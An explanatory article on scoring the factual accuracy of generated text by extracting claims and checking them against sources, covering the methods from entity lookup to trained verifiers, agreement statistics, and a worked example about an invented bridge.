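# Scoring the factual accuracy of generated text by extracting claims and checking them against sources

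## What the score is and how it is computed

Large language models write fluent text that often mixes true and false statements. Claim-based factuality scoring methods automatically measure how much of such a text a trusted source supports. A program splits the text into short factual claims, discards opinions and other uncheckable statements, compares each remaining claim with the source, and reports the percentage that the source supports. The source can be a document that the model had to summarise, an encyclopedia, or a set of web search results. Researchers use the percentage to compare models and to find errors in single answers, and some also train models to raise it.

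Sentences are too coarse a unit to score, though scoring them whole would be simpler. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that the average sentence in a ChatGPT biography contained about 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. A single right-or-wrong label for such a sentence would ignore either the unsupported part or the supported part.

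### The four steps

A language model first extracts claims from the text, often reading one sentence at a time with the rest as context. Each claim should contain one piece of information and make sense on its own, so the model replaces pronouns with names. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualisation.

The next step filters out statements that no source could confirm or refute. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) count a claim as verifiable if it describes a single event or state, and they exclude personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals and advice. The extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also exclude headings and statements that information is lacking, but they keep attributed speech. For example, a source can confirm that a minister predicted a recession, whether or not the recession happens. Many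 systems extract and filter claims in the same pass.

A verifier then checks whether the source supports each claim. The earliest methods compared strings or database entries, while most current ones use another language model. If the source is large, a search first retrieves the passages most likely to be relevant to the claim.

The last step is a division:

supported-claim percentage = 100 × (extracted claims that the source supports) ÷ (all extracted claims)

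"All extracted claims" means those that remain after filtering. Researchers usually call the same quantity factual precision and write it as a fraction between 0 and 1. Every claim has the same weight, regardless of its importance. To score a model, Min and colleagues average the percentages for its answers, leaving out prompts it declined to answer. An answer with six claims therefore counts as much as one with sixty.

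Extracting and verifying the claims takes most of the time, since the final arithmetic is trivial. Rajendhran and colleagues calculated that VeriScore, a 2024 scorer that checks claims against Google results, takes about 100 seconds to score a typical answer of 14 sentences. Such an answer yields 23 claims, and scoring it requires 14 model calls for extraction, 23 searches and 23 more model calls for verification.

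### A worked example

Suppose that the source is a short notice about an invented bridge. The Lindal bridge opened on 14 May 1998, is 1,204 metres long and cost 310 million crowns; its chief engineer was Marta Oslen. A model produces this:

"The Lindal bridge, opened in May 1998 by engineer Marta Oslen, is about 1.2 kilometres long. It cost 130 million crowns and is among the country's most beautiful bridges. It replaced a ferry."

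The remark about beauty is an opinion, and the filter drops it. Six claims remain.

| Claim | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Lindal bridge opened in May 1998. | Opening on 14 May 1998 | Supported |
| Marta Oslen opened the Lindal bridge. | Oslen as chief engineer, nothing on who opened it | Not supported (source silent) |
| Marta Oslen is an engineer. | Oslen as chief engineer | Supported |
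| The Lindal bridge is about 1.2 kilometres long. | A length of 1,204 metres | Supported |
| The Lindal bridge cost 130 million crowns. | A cost of 310 million crowns | Not supported (contradicted) |
| The Lindal bridge replaced a ferry. | Nothing about a ferry | Not supported (source silent) |

The source supports three of the six claims, so the score is 50%. If the program had scored whole sentences and counted a sentence as correct only when everything in it was right, the score would have been zero out of three.

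Some of these verdicts are harder to reach than they look. The string "1.2 kilometres" appears nowhere in the notice, so the verifier has to convert units and allow for rounding. Conversely, Oslen's name and the bridge's both appear in the source, but the claim that she opened it does not. The filter also affects the score. If it had let the remark about beauty through and the verifier had found no support for it, the same text would have scored three out of seven, or 43%.

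### Supported is not the same as true

The score measures whether the sources support each claim, not whether the claim is true. The last claim counts against the model even if a ferry did cross the water at Lindal before 1998, and the first counts in the model's favour even if the notice misprinted the year and the claim is false.

Min and colleagues deliberately measure whether a source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. They argue that the standard should be a source that the people using the text consider reliable, since sources conflict and a scorer has no access to the facts themselves. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict version of the definition, in which a claim counts as supported if the source contains at least one passage that supports it beyond debate.

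A factuality score depends on the source used to check the claims, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know what that source was. Min and colleagues took 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three of them. In a larger test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked biography claims first against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote at length, the percentage of supported claims was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia, although the text and the verifier were the same.

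Most scorers also give the same verdict to claims the sources contradict and claims they don't mention, as the Lindal table does. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish the two. Their system estimates the probability that each claim is true given the passages it has retrieved, and labels the claim true above one half, false below it, and unverified at exactly one half. Their formula for precision still divides by all the claims. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) instead leaves claims labeled "Not known" out of the percentage. On the Lindal text, that would remove two claims, about the ferry and about Oslen opening the bridge, and raise the score to three out of four, or 75%.

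### Comparing the verdicts with people's

A verifier makes mistakes, so researchers test it against human judgement. Annotators label the same claims against the source. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of claims for which the verifier's label matches the annotators' label.

Raw agreement makes a verifier look better than it is when one label dominates. If annotators find 90 of 100 claims supported, a verifier that labels every claim "supported" without looking at the source agrees with them 90% of the time but catches no errors.

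Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The rubber-stamp checker labels every claim "supported" and the annotators label 90% of claims that way, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.90 + 0.00 × 0.10 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so the numerator is zero and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative kappa. The correction for chance can also be large for judges that don't rubber-stamp. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models as graders of medical text, cites a dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

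Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss's kappa is for more. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The disagreement expected by chance is calculated from everyone's pooled labels, which gives the rubber-stamp checker an alpha of about −0.05. By convention, social scientists rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80.

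These corrections can give a low score to raters who agree on most cases, if most cases have the same label. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who each checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether the dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of the 60 (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that about half the eyes passed, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect starts to show once one label covers more than 60% of cases. Generated text is often near or past that point. In the data that Rajendhran and colleagues assembled, between 59% and 68% of claims were labeled "supported".

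A low kappa can thus come from lopsided data as well as from poor judgement, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Agreement on each label separately is more informative still. For the dogs it was 94% on passes and 22% on failures, so the low kappa did reflect the examiners' difficulty in agreeing on which eyes should fail. The two annotators in the study by Amatya and colleagues also disagreed about factual claims, giving matching labels to 78% of them, with a kappa of 0.50. A verifier can hardly be expected to match both annotators better than they match each other.

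Another way to grade a verifier is to measure how well it finds errors. Precision is then the share of the claims it flags as unsupported that the annotators also found unsupported. (This differs from factual precision, which scores the text rather than the verifier.) Recall is the share of the annotators' unsupported claims that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. The rubber-stamp checker flags nothing, so its recall and F1 on unsupported claims are zero, even though its F1 on supported claims is 0.95.

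*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses macro-F1, the average of those two F1 scores, because supported claims dominate its data. The rubber-stamp checker would get 0.47. *EAVer* also reports the false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a verifier marks as supported, which is 100% for the rubber-stamp checker. When judging from memory without a search, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, marked about nine in ten unsupported claims as supported on two benchmarks, and its macro-F1 scores were 0.50 and 0.54. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, still marked 69% and 42% of them as supported under the same conditions.

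All of these measures require the verifier and the annotators to judge the same list of claims, but extraction does not always produce the same list. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. To handle this, Zheng and colleagues pair each extracted claim with a similar one in a reference list, grade the verdicts only on those pairs, and score extraction separately with F1.

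### Single claims and averages

A scorer can misjudge many claims and still report the correct percentage, because wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones. Errors in the same direction add up. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts the claim about the Lindal ferry and wrongly rejects the one about the bridge's length. It misjudges two of the six claims but reports 50%, which is correct. A better verifier that errs only on the ferry claim agrees with the annotators on five of the six claims but reports 67%.

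In tests by Min and colleagues, a verifier that was worse at judging single claims gave a more accurate average. Their annotators found that Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. One automatic verifier used ChatGPT as the judge; another combined a version of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, with a second check based on word probabilities. The ChatGPT verifier was clearly better at finding unsupported claims, with an F1 of 80 out of 100 against 71. But most of its mistakes were unsupported claims that it accepted, so its average was too high, at 65.1%. The LLaMA verifier wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected, and its average was 58.7%.

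The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the score is used. Software that marks doubtful sentences for a reader needs correct verdicts on individual claims. If the score is used to rank models, the averages must be correct or at least in the right order, and researchers often report a correlation for this purpose. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, describe correlation with human ratings as a common way to validate a new metric.

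Correlations also tend to be higher for averages. Rajendhran and colleagues compared the scores of their faster method with VeriScore's and found a correlation of 0.80 across single answers and 0.94 across whole systems. VeriScore is also automatic, so neither figure measures agreement with people. In addition, correlation doesn't reveal a constant error. If a scorer gave every system ten points too many, all its percentages would be wrong, but they would still correlate perfectly with the human scores and rank the systems correctly.

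## 2017 to 2022: matching names, dates, numbers and relations

The earliest scorers checked names, dates, numbers and simple relations between them, which a program can look up, but did not try to judge what a sentence means. Summarisation models of the time often got these details wrong. According to *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), their errors most often involved names, numbers and pronouns, and less often negation or common sense.

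### Looking up names and numbers

A lookup pipeline starts with a named-entity recogniser, a small model that tags the people, places, organisations, dates and amounts in the generated text. Rules then convert each item to a standard form. "14 May 1998" and "5/14/98" both become 1998-05-14, lengths become metres, and a list of aliases maps "the UN" to "United Nations". The program converts the source in the same way, searches it for each item, and reports the share of items it finds.

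The text about the invented Lindal bridge contains five such items: the bridge's name, May 1998, Marta Oslen, 1.2 kilometres and 130 million crowns. A plain string search finds the first three in the notice, so the score is 60%. If the program also converts the notice's 1,204 metres to kilometres and rounds, the length matches too, and the score rises to 80% with only the cost unmatched.

Checking the same text claim by claim gave 50%. The lookup score is higher because Oslen's name is in the notice, so the unsupported claim that she opened the bridge passes. The claim about the ferry doesn't affect that score because "ferry" is neither a name nor a number.

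Using a single percentage tolerance to allow for rounding in all numbers would accept wrong dates. A tolerance of 0.4% would let 1.2 match 1.204, but it would also let any year from 1991 to 2005 match 1998.

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, avoided the problem by ignoring dates, times and numerals, which they thought too variable in form to match reliably. They counted only names of people, places, buildings, organisations, national or religious groups, and events:

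entity precision = named entities in the output that occur in the source ÷ all named entities in the output

Their matching rule ignores capitals and accepts a name if any word in it occurs in the source, not counting words like "the". "Harvard University" therefore matches "Harvard". The rule also accepts some wrong names. If the Lindal text had credited a Marta Berg, the rule would have accepted the name because "Marta" is in the notice. The actual Lindal text scores 100% because both its names are in the notice and the rule does not check the cost, which is wrong.

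The measure catches names that a model has made up. One summary in Nan and colleagues' data compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with "those in the UK", a country that the article never mentioned. Names missing from the article were also common in the training data. In XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, only 79% of the names in the human-written summaries occurred in the articles, because the "summary" is often the article's first sentence and the "article" is the rest. Nan and colleagues removed the training examples with unmatched names, about a third of the total, and retrained their model. On a test set filtered in the same way, its entity precision rose from 93.6% to 98.2%.

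A manual check of the measure on ten reference summaries found no tagging or matching errors, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

A summary can get perfect entity precision by naming almost nothing. Nan and colleagues therefore also computed recall, the share of the entities in a human-written summary that also appear in the generated one. Recall against the full source would make little sense, because any short summary of a long paper leaves out most of the paper's entities. In *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022), about 62% of the entities in the model's summaries occurred in the source articles, but the summaries contained only 6% of the articles' entities.

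### Comparing a report with a table

Looking up names and numbers separately can't show whether they belong together. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) had already built a checker for such pairings in text generated from tables. They gathered about 4,900 professionally written basketball reports, each paired with an average of 628 statistics from the game, and trained models to write such reports from the statistics.

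Their checker pairs every player, team or city in a sentence with every number in it. A classifier then gives each pair a type, such as points or rebounds, or marks it as unrelated. From a sentence in which the Atlanta Hawks beat the Miami Heat 103–95, it should extract the record (Miami Heat, 95, points). The score, called relation generation precision, is the share of distinct extracted records that appear in the table. A report that credits one player's points to another scores lower, even though the name and the number are both in the table.

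Wiseman and colleagues trained the classifier without hand labels. A program labelled each pair by looking up which statistics in the table had that name and value. If several did, as when a player has nine rebounds and nine assists, any of them counted as correct in training. The classifier was right on over 90% of held-out data, but it recovered only about 60% of the relations found in both the tables and the reports. The score ignores any relation the classifier fails to extract.

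They also asked crowd workers to count the facts in sampled sentences that the table supported or contradicted. For four neural models, the automatic scores were 48%, 58%, 61% and 69%. Dividing the workers' supported facts by all the facts they counted gives 42%, 56%, 68% and 67%, which ranks the models in nearly the same order. The two measures were further apart for reports by human writers, at 92% and 74%. A program that pasted statistics into fixed sentences scored 99% on the automatic measure.

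### Subject, relation, object

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to prose in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*. They represented each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lindal bridge, cost, 310 million crowns), and compared the triples in a generated Wikipedia introduction with those in the real one.

Extraction tools differ in how they name the relation. As *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes, some tools simply copy the words between subject and object. With those, "the bridge cost 310 million" and "the bridge came in at 310 million" produce triples that don't match. Goodrich and colleagues instead had their models choose from a fixed list of relations in Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. Their score is:

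factual accuracy = generated triples that also occur in the reference ÷ generated triples whose subject and relation both occur in the reference

The denominator leaves out any claim the reference doesn't address. With the Lindal notice as the reference, the wrong cost would count against the text because the notice gives a cost. The claim that Oslen opened the bridge would be left out because the notice doesn't mention who opened it.

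The best extractor was a neural network that generated triples directly from the text. About 72% of its triples matched the Wikidata labels, and it found 61% of the labelled triples. It was much better at some relations than others; an earlier version had an F1 of 0.96 on dates of birth and 0.54 on film casts. Some of its apparent errors were gaps in Wikidata. When two people checked triples that didn't match the labels, they judged 78% of them true.

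To test the score, four people rated the factual accuracy of 30 generated introductions about actors and 30 about random subjects. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each automatic score and these ratings. ROUGE-2, the most common kind of baseline, counts two-word sequences shared with the reference.

| Automatic score | Actors | Random subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Triples with fixed relations | 0.67 | 0.45 |
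| ROUGE-2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Triples with copied relation words | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The fixed list clearly helped, but the lead over ROUGE-2, which doesn't check facts, is too small to mean much with 30 texts in each set.

Goodrich's score also needs a human-written reference, which most generated texts lack. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) removed that requirement by comparing a summary's triples with those in the article itself. *Optimizing Factual Accuracy in Text Generation through Dynamic Knowledge Selection* (2023) still reported triple precision, along with a second measure called FactScore. This FactScore is the precision of relations between entities and is unrelated to the FActScore of Min and colleagues.

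### Adding time, place and negation

SRLScore, the metric introduced in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023), represents a fact with seven slots: agent, negation, relation, patient (the thing acted on), recipient, time and location. The sentence "Mueller gave Mary a book yesterday in Berlin" becomes (Mueller, none, gave, a book, Mary, yesterday, in Berlin). A subject–relation–object triple has no slot for negation, time or location. An active sentence and its passive version also fill SRLScore's slots in the same way, but they may produce different triples.

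The program compares each tuple from the summary with every tuple from the source and keeps the best match:

SRLScore = average over summary tuples of the highest support from any source tuple

Support is the average similarity across the slots that the summary tuple fills. Empty slots don't count, so leaving out a date doesn't lower a summary's support. The similarity can be an exact match, word overlap, or closeness between word vectors, which represent meaning as numbers.

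Using seven slots instead of three raised the correlation with human ratings on all three test sets of news summaries, from 0.62 to 0.67 on the first, from 0.13 to 0.20 on XSum and from 0.41 to 0.43 on the third. The correlation is still poor on XSum, where summaries reword the article heavily.

Two examples from that set show how SRLScore goes wrong. In one, the article reported that "former England fast bowler Chris Tremlett" had announced his retirement, but the summary named "former England seamer James Tremlett". Human raters gave the summary 0, and SRLScore gave it 0.87. Three of the five words in the summary's agent slot also occur in the article's, for a similarity of 0.6. The other two slots match fully, so the average is (0.6 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.87. The wrong first name lowers the score exactly as much as "seamer", a legitimate word for a fast bowler. In the other example, the article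 reported that the head of a Japanese advertising group was stepping down after an employee's suicide, and the summary said the chief executive was resigning after a worker killed herself. The raters gave this summary full marks, but SRLScore gave it 0.10.

The negation slot detects a "not" that a summary adds, because the filled slot fails to match the source, but it misses one that the summary drops. If the source reads "the bridge has not opened" and the summary reads "the bridge has opened", the summary's negation slot is empty, so the formula skips it and the false statement can get full marks.

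### Annotating the errors by hand

You can't tell which errors a metric finds from its correlation with ratings. For *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) therefore had people mark every error in computer-written basketball stories, to produce a list of errors for testing metrics.

Three annotators read each story and label each error as a wrong number, a wrong name, a wrong word, a context error, an uncheckable statement or something else. Days of the week count as names. "Out-scored" is a wrong word if the team had fewer points. A context error is literally true but misleading. For example, "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" suggests that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when he played for their opponents. Annotators look for the fewest corrections, so if changing either one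 name or three numbers would fix a sentence, they mark the name. The final list of errors follows the majority of annotators.

The annotators judge whether a statement is true in the real world, not whether the system's data supports it. They therefore don't count a lucky guess about a team's next opponent as an error, although a source-based score would treat it as unsupported.

Annotating errors by hand is slow and expensive. The qualifying test required crowd workers to find at least 70% of the known errors in a story. Of the 18 who tried it, four passed and three stayed for the main task. Each story of about 300 words took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 in total. The annotators found 418 errors in 21 stories, roughly 20 per story, and their agreement on the type of error was good, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.79. In *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective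 Reproduction Study*, Thomson and Reiter later compared three rounds of annotation by the same people. The average number of errors was steady overall but varied more for individual systems and error types.

Wiseman's checker did badly against this list. An extended version found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and could not detect the other types of error. Only 57% of the number errors and 76% of the name errors it reported were real. Earlier papers had published relation generation scores above 90%, including one by Rebuffel and colleagues, whose system averaged 15 errors per story in Thomson and Reiter's sample. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) suggest that the checker does badly because its training data contains only facts that are in the tables, so it never learns to recognize invented ones. It also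 can't check half-time scores, because the tables list points by quarter and the pipeline doesn't add them up.

### The 2021 shared task

The next year Thomson and Reiter ran an open competition to find better checkers. Teams received 60 annotated stories for training, and the organisers tested their methods on 30 more. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) reports each method's recall and precision in finding the annotated errors.

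| Recall / precision, % | Names | Numbers | Words | Context | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles–UPF | 75 / 85 | 78 / 75 | 51 / 48 | 0 / – | 69 / 76 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 36 / 97 | 70 / 42 | 35 / 30 | 0 / – | 52 / 49 |
| Laval, automatic | 59 / 79 | 44 / 35 | 36 / 14 | 0 / – | 50 / 33 |
| Eurecom | 0 / – | 21 / 33 | 1 / 10 | 0 / – | 8 / 31 |
| Laval, with one human annotator | 92 / 94 | 86 / 88 | 68 / 73 | 75 / 40 | 84 / 88 |

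The methods closest to pure lookup did worst. Eurecom turned each claim into a database query, and Laval's automatic version looked up names and numbers by row and column. The Japanese team's rules were almost always right when they flagged a name, but they missed about two thirds of the wrong names. The winning automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, instead generated true sentences from the game data, picked out those closest in meaning to the sentence being checked, and used a language model to compare them and mark the errors.

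No automatic method found any context errors, and the winning method could not have, because it read one sentence at a time. Every automatic method missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. Only 27 of these were simple mix-ups of a name and a statistic. Another 26 were wrong comparisons between the teams, such as one team "out-scoring" the other 28–28, and 14 were in phrases like "the only other Net to reach double figures". Verifying such a phrase requires knowing every player's score and which players the story has already mentioned.

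Wrong names and numbers made up 65% of the errors in the training stories, so a perfect checker for both would still have missed the other 35%, most of which were wrong words. Thomson and Reiter expected the harder errors to become a larger share as systems stopped making the easy ones.

### Where exact matching still works

Exact matching has practical advantages that later methods lack. A string search takes a fraction of a second and needs no calls to a large model. With a fixed entity tagger, it also gives the same result every time, unlike VeriScore. Its verdicts are easy to audit because a reader can see which item failed and search the source for it. Wiseman and colleagues made the same point about their extracted records. The more elaborate tuple methods are slower. SRLScore took 2.35 seconds per news summary, and 19 seconds with an optional step that links pronouns to names.

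Matching becomes less reliable as the text becomes more free-form. It rejects correct statements that are paraphrased, accepts correct names placed in a false relation, and carries errors in tagging or extraction into the score. In their 2025 review, Malin and colleagues still consider exact matching very useful for multiple-choice questions and single-name answers, and often the best option for yes-or-no answers. A list of accepted aliases makes it less rigid but requires extra data collection. A looser version, common in question answering, only requires the correct answer to appear somewhere in the output, so a model isn't penalised for adding detail. They consider exact matching unlikely to work for summaries, where many different wordings can be equally faithful.

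## 2019 to 2025: matching by meaning

Exact matching rejects paraphrases, so around 2019 researchers began using neural networks to compare meanings. At first they measured how similar two texts were, and later they checked whether one text supported the other.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network assigns to a word or sentence. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. BERTScore (2019) matches the words of a generated text with those of a reference text by the similarity of their embeddings, then combines the similarities into a version of F1 that gives partial credit for similar words.

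A source passage can be close in meaning to a claim without supporting it, because a false statement is usually about the same things as the true one. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a notice about research grants. One version of a sentence says that additional funding "may be available" and the other says that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

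Numbers cause similar problems. The years 1998 and 1989 contain the same digits and differ in only two positions, while 1998 and 2001 differ in all four but are much closer in time. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that numbers that look alike often get more similar embeddings than numbers that are close in value. Only five of the tested models tracked value better than spelling. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 54% on a retrieval test that depended on numerical details, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worst on four-digit whole numbers, the form that years take, where they scored no better than chance.

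An embedding checker could therefore accept a summary that dates the Lindal bridge to 1989. Embeddings are better suited to searching for passages on the same subject as a claim, which another method can then use to check the claim.

### Asking the same questions of both texts

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduces QAGS, a metric that checks whether questions get the same answers from a summary as from its source. QAGS picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers. One model writes questions that have those answers, and QAGS keeps the 20 most probable questions. A second model answers each question twice, once using only the summary and once using only the source. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers, measured as F1.

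Their example is a summary of a rugby league report. The answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" is "Kevin Sinfield" in the summary and "Joel Moon" in the article, so the overlap is 0. The question of who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time has the answer "Ryan Hall" in the summary and no answer in the article, which also counts as 0. The answer to "How many matches did they win?" is "six matches" in both, so the overlap is 1. The score over these three questions would be one third, and a reader could use the mismatched answers to find the errors.

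QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap metric and 0.28 for BERTScore. On 239 of the heavily reworded XSum summaries, QAGS's correlation fell to 0.17 and BERTScore's to 0.03. The human ratings were also less reliable on XSum, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34, compared with 0.51 on the CNN and Daily Mail set. On the latter set, QAGS's correlation rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20, but only to 0.58 with 50.

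*QuestEval* (2021) adds a second set of questions, written from the source, to check what the summary leaves out. According to *QFS-Composer* (2026), QuestEval weights these questions by importance, and its formula also includes the probability that a question has an answer. Only the questions written from the summary test whether the source supports the summary's claims.

Both metrics depend on how well two models perform. A vague question or a wrong answer lowers the score of a faithful summary, and a claim goes unchecked if no question is generated about it. Malin and colleagues add that the method works better for facts stated outright in the source than for facts a reader has to infer. It is also slow, because every summary needs many questions and twice as many answers.

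### Entailment, one sentence at a time

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A factuality scorer has to make nearly the same judgment about a source and a claim, but early attempts to use entailment models on summaries did little better than guessing.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to length. Entailment models had learned from pairs of single sentences, and researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example, a model that read an entire document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. For the same example, the entailment probabilities were:

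| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, keeps the highest value in each column, which is the best support that any one source sentence gives, and averages them:

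(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67

The result is close to the percentage of supported claims if each sentence counts as one claim and two of the three pass. The score of 0.04 also shows which sentence failed. Without that sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

Taking the maximum has drawbacks. A summary sentence that combines facts from two source sentences may get a low value from each. If an article reports a figure and corrects it further down, a summary with the old figure still gets the full score, because only the most supportive source sentence counts. A single mistaken high value can also give a false sentence a high score. Laban and colleagues' second version, SummaC-Conv, reduces this last problem by sorting each column's values into a 50-bin histogram and learning a weight for each bin.

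They tested both versions on six collections of news summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. The share of consistent summaries ranged from 6% to 91%, so they used balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on consistent summaries and accuracy on inconsistent ones. A checker that guesses or always returns the same label scores 50%.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, % | Documents per minute |
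|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4 | 433 |
| SummaC-ZS | 72.1 | 435 |
| QuestEval | 69.4 | 23 |
| Entailment on whole documents | 61.3 | 6,200 |
| Looking up names | 56.8 | 55,900 |

The choice of training data mattered as much as the method. SummaC-Conv scored only 62.4% with an entailment model trained on image captions. The best entailment model was trained partly on VitaminC, a more recent dataset. It was much less sensitive to text length and reached 72.1% even on whole documents and whole summaries.

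### Verifiers trained for the job

The next step was to train models on the checking task itself. AlignScore (2023), a model with 355 million parameters, was trained on 4.7 million examples. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains that these came from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification, all converted into pairs of a context and a claim. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (word fragments), scores each output sentence against every chunk, then averages the sentences' best scores. SummaC uses the same arithmetic, but AlignScore's chunks hold several sentences, so the model can combine facts from neighbouring ones.

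Tang, Laban and Durrett trained *MiniCheck* (2024) on far less data and put most of their effort into making the examples hard. In one method, GPT-4 takes a claim containing several facts. For each fact, it writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined, and then it writes a document that includes all the sentences. Leaving one of them out produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. The other method has GPT-4 summarise part of a real document, then deletes the document's sentences one at a time and checks which facts lose their support. Because the supported and unsupported versions hardly differ in topic or wording, the model has to check every fact in a claim and connect information across sentences. The largest model has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 of these examples plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

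Tang and colleagues combined ten human-labelled datasets into a test set, LLM-AggreFact, which covers summaries, answers based on search results, and claims from Wikipedia. They also tested general language models, which need no special training. The prompt contains the document, the claim and an instruction to decide whether the document supports the claim.

| Verifier | Type | Balanced accuracy, % | Cost of the test, $ |
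|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompted language model | 75.3 | 107 |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | Trained verifier | 74.7 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompted language model | 74.1 | 165 |
| AlignScore | Trained verifier | 70.4 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted language model | 69.6 | 4.75 |
| SummaC-ZS | Entailment | 67.9 | 0.85 |
| QAFactEval | Question answering | 66.5 | 1.87 |
| SummaC-Conv | Entailment | 62.1 | 0.85 |

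MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, which matters for a scorer that checks dozens of claims per answer. SummaC-Conv, which had scored highest on its own benchmark, came last of these eight, well behind the version that takes the maximum. The cut-off between "supported" and "not supported" may be part of the reason. Laban and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset, while Tang and colleagues used the midpoint of the scale for all of them, as a user with unlabelled text would have to. The weights that SummaC-Conv learned from artificial errors in news summaries may also work poorly on other text.

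Even the best verifiers were far from perfect. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, none of them exceeded 60%.

### Checking without splitting

Tang and colleagues questioned whether verifiers need sentences split into separate facts, since splitting multiplies the number of checks. They split each sentence, usually into two to four facts, had the verifier check each one, and counted the sentence as supported only if every fact passed. Splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and roughly doubled the cost, from $107 to $212. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for AlignScore and 1.2 for SummaC-ZS, but fell by 1.4 for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck and 3.3 for SummaC-Conv.

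Accumulated errors may explain the lack of a clear gain. A verifier that reads the whole sentence makes one decision, but one that checks each fact separately has several chances to err. If the second verifier correctly accepts 95% of supported facts and its errors are independent, it will pass a fully supported sentence with three facts only 86% of the time.

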